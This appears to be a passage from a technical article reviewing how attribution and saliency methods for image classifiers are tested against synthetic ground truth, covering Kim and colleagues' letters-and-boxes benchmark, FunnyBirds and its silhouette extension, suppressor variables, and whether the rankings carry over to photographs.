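Kim and colleagues tested ten explanation methods, some in several versions, and counted an explanation as successful if more than half of its importance lay on the right objects. On the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation did not. Even the better methods put less importance on the right object when the picture also contained irrelevant objects. Only one version of DeepLIFT, which compares the network's response to the image with its response to a reference image, succeeded on every combination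 that mixed relevant and irrelevant objects.

All methods did worse on the complex rules. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely passed on average, and Grad-CAM fell further. With one exception, no method succeeded on all the mixed combinations of any complex rule. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network followed, so a user couldn't have worked out the rule from its maps. Networks trained to resist small malicious changes gave better gradient maps on the simple rules, but the drop on complex rules remained.

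Some of this drop may come from the reference, because a known rule doesn't always determine how important each object is. Under the conditional rule above, a picture with both boxes and the letter B gets the answer 1. Removing the objects one at a time gives:

| Object removed | New answer | Importance by removal | Should be marked, according to Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 1 | 0 | Yes |
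| Small box | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Letter B | 1 | 0 | No |

Kim and colleagues expect both boxes to be marked, because the rule checks both. But without the large box, the letter B gives the same answer, so the intervention formula gives the large box no importance. In a picture with only the large box and an A, removing either object leaves the answer at 0. The formula gives neither object any importance, but Kim and colleagues expect the large box to be marked.

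The paper also replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Every method now scored far below the threshold on its worst combination, even for the simple rules. The paper calls the results on black backgrounds an "optimistic upper bound" for more realistic images. Very little noise is enough to cause such a drop, because the large box covers only 100 of the 4,096 pixels. If each pixel in the box has an importance of 1 and every other pixel has 0.025, the pixels outside the box add up to 99.9, and the box holds only about half of the total importance. A user would still see a bright box on an almost black map and probably call it a good explanation.

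### Removing a beak and rendering the bird again

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measure what a trained network uses instead of inferring it. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, and chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as imaginary bird species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random objects in the background and varying light and viewpoints. To measure the beak's importance in an image, they render the scene again without the beak and subtract the new class score from the old one. The renderer shows whatever was behind the beak, so they don't have to choose between filling the gap with a grey patch and painting in a plausible background.

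A network trained only on complete birds might still respond unpredictably to a bird with no beak, so the training set includes birds with missing parts. If the remaining parts fit several species, the network learns to divide the probability equally among them.

The dataset comes with several tests. Some check whether keeping only the marked parts preserves the prediction, whether removing them changes it, and whether the explanation marks parts that don't matter. Another compares the explanation's ranking of the parts by importance with the measured ranking. A third kind uses explanations for two other species, each of which shares two parts with the bird, and checks whether each explanation favours the parts shared with its species.

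Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Among the methods that can be applied to any trained network, Integrated Gradients did best on average. LIME was about as good at finding the relevant parts, but the amounts of importance it gave them were not meaningful. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss relevant parts, perhaps because the parts are small and the maps these methods produce are coarse. BagNet got the highest overall score. This network processes small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, so importance maps describe it more accurately than they describe most networks.

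All the methods had trouble ranking the parts correctly. Hesse and colleagues suggest that existing methods can't reliably convey relative importance, or that one number per region is too simple a description of a network. The design of the birds may also contribute. For any species, there are 3 + 2 + 3 + 8 + 5 = 21 other combinations that differ from it in just one part. Since the dataset uses only 50 combinations, about two thirds of the species should differ from every other species in at least two parts. Any four parts are enough to identify one of these species, so a perfectly trained network would give it the same probability whichever single part was missing.

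The test compares raw scores, which may still fall when the probability doesn't. But the "true" ranking of the parts could rest on small differences that never affect the classifier's answer. The classifier that accepts either a duck's head or water has the same problem. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing single parts assumes a simplified network that handles each part separately. Their tests that remove several marked parts together are less affected.

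The measurements also cover only whole parts. If removing the beak lowers the score by 0.4, the measurement doesn't show whether the network responded to the beak's shape, its colour, or only its tip. A map that marked just the tip would get the same result as one that spread the same importance over the whole beak.

### The same birds as silhouettes

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended FunnyBirds to black-and-white silhouettes. They dropped three species because some differ only in colour, leaving 47. Their ResNet-50 reached an average F1 score of 0.89, which combines the share of its answers for a species that are right with the share of that species' birds it identifies. They point out that the network's mistakes don't invalidate the ground truth, because removing a part shows how much the network used it even when the prediction is wrong. In this respect, the dataset's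 ground truth is more reliable than one that depends on 99% accuracy.

They tested nine methods in all, six of them on images:

| Method | Similarity (higher is better) | AUC (higher is better) | Divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Plain gradients | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
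| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

Similarity measures how much the explanation and the ground truth overlap when both are treated as distributions of importance, and 1 means they are identical. AUC measures how well the explanation separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, and 0.5 is chance. Divergence measures how far the explanation's distribution is from the ground truth's, and 0 is a perfect match.

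LIME is best by two of the scores and worst by the third. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute its high AUC to the segmentation algorithm, which easily separates a white bird from a black background. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, uses the same superpixels and has the second-highest AUC. A high AUC here therefore mostly shows that a method has found the bird, as a localisation score would. LIME's low similarity suggests that it divides the importance wrongly among the bird's parts, though the differences in similarity between methods are small. For the three leading methods, similarity varied by about 0.43 from image to image, more than their average score, which suggests most images scored close to 0 or 1.

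Silhouettes also lose one advantage of the original birds, because a colour image can be rendered again without a part to show what was behind it. The paper describes removing a part by turning its pixels black. An eye lies inside the outline of the head, so blackening it leaves a hole. If the training silhouettes had no such holes, the network's response to an unfamiliar picture becomes part of the ground truth again.

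The other three methods are LORE, which the researchers tested on tables of numbers, and two versions of T-SHAP, which they tested on sequences made from the birds' outlines. RISE had the highest similarity on the sequences (0.522), and plain gradients had the highest on the tables (0.980). The result on the tables is near-perfect because the gradient method and the ground truth are nearly the same calculation. To get the ground truth for the tables, the researchers lower each number by one hundredth of its range and record the change in the output, which is close to computing a derivative because the step is so small.

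### Pixels that help without predicting the label

If a network detected a watermark only to correct the colours beneath it, the watermark would be a suppressor variable, a feature that helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature.

Two pixels are enough to show how this works. Suppose that half the photographs in a collection show a duck, and half of each kind were taken in sunshine. Let y be 1 if there is a duck and −1 if not, and let n be 1 in sunshine and −1 on a dull day. Pixel 1 is where the duck would be, and its brightness, measured from the average, is y + n. Pixel 2 shows only the light, so its brightness is n. The classifier

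score = pixel 1 − pixel 2 = (y + n) − n = y

is always right. Pixel 2 alone is useless, since it has the same values with and without a duck. Pixel 1 alone allows an accuracy of at most 75%, because a value of 0 can mean a duck on a dull day or sunshine without a duck.

The intervention formula, with each pixel's average value of 0 as the replacement, gives:

| Photograph | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Score | Importance of pixel 1 | Importance of pixel 2 |
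|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck, sunshine | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Duck, dull day | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No duck, sunshine | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| No duck, dull day | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

For the duck on a dull day, all the credit goes to a pixel that has nothing to do with ducks.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) drew attention to this problem in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*. They showed that a model of brain recordings can give a large weight to a channel that contains none of the signal of interest. They proposed looking at how each channel varies with the model's output. In the example, the covariance with the score is 1 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2, so their method would mark only pixel 1.

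In *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022) required that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Most of the methods they tested could not distinguish suppressors from informative features. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the approach to generated images of Tetris-like shapes and found that popular methods often did no better than random maps or edge detectors.

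Under Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' definition of ground truth, those results don't necessarily count against the methods, because pixel 2 does contribute to the model's output. Covering it would reduce the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 75%. An engineer who wants to know what could make the classifier fail needs to see pixel 2 marked, but that mark would mislead a biologist who uses the map to learn what distinguishes photographs of ducks. Both uses are reasonable, but one map can't serve both unless it reports a pixel's effect on the output separately from its association with the label.

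This matters for any dataset that treats a uniform or random background as irrelevant. If the CLEVR-XAI network uses the floor to correct for the lighting, the floor is a suppressor, and a map that marks it loses points even though the map describes the network correctly. FunnyBirds handles this better because Hesse and colleagues remove each background object and treat it as unimportant only if the class score falls by less than 5%.

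### Do the results carry over to photographs?

Nobody can test directly whether a ranking on generated images predicts the ranking on photographs, because the true ranking on photographs is unknown. But if generated images predicted it well, different generated datasets should at least agree with each other. They agree only in part:

| Method | CLEVR-XAI | Letters and boxes, simple rules | FunnyBirds | Silhouettes |
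|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | Best | Passed on average | A version for transformers came second overall | Not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | Good, with a suitable reference colour | Passed on average | Best on average of the methods usable on any network | High similarity, AUC near chance |
| Guided Backpropagation | Good | Failed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grad-CAM | Worst | Passed on average | Missed relevant parts | Not tested |

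LRP and Integrated Gradients did fairly well on most of these datasets, while the results for Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM conflict. Arras and colleagues report that their results are the opposite of those from the randomisation tests, which Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed. They suspect that tests on randomised networks are too far removed from the prediction being explained. Both results could be correct, since the tests used different networks and measure different things. Guided Backpropagation can find the right object in a scene but still be unreliable at showing which details of the object mattered.

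Rankings of explanation methods can change with the network even when the images stay the same. On FunnyBirds, RISE and Input×Gradient swapped places between networks, and the methods that work on any network consistently scored higher with VGG16 than with ResNet-50. A ranking that changes between networks on the same computer-generated images is unlikely to hold for a different network on photographs.

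The evidence on realism is also mixed. The stadium photographs lowered scores sharply, but real backgrounds and textured birds left Hesse and colleagues' results largely unchanged, because the networks learned to ignore the added backgrounds and textures. The scoring may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues divide by the importance of the whole picture, so noise in the background lowers the score, while Hesse and colleagues rank a bird's parts against each other, which leaves the background out.

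Some findings from computer-generated images match those of other studies. On the simple rules, Kim and colleagues broadly confirm what Yang and Kim found with objects pasted into photographs. Hesse and colleagues examined ProtoPNet, a network that explains its answer by pairing patches of the test image with similar-looking patches from training images. The two patches contained the same part of a bird in only 510 of 1,000 cases, and 26.3% of the patches from the test images contained no bird part at all. An earlier study had also found that ProtoPNet's similarities often didn't make sense to human participants. Hesse and colleagues conclude from such agreement that their findings seem to carry over well to real data, but they recommend testing on photographs too.

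A finding from computer-generated images is more likely to hold for photographs when it has a known cause that also applies to photographs. For example, Integrated Gradients with a black reference and methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel value give black pixels no importance, whether the pixels show a rendered cube or a photographed black dog. Grad-CAM's last place on CLEVR-XAI is harder to apply to photographs because the ranking depends on object size, and objects in ImageNet are usually large.
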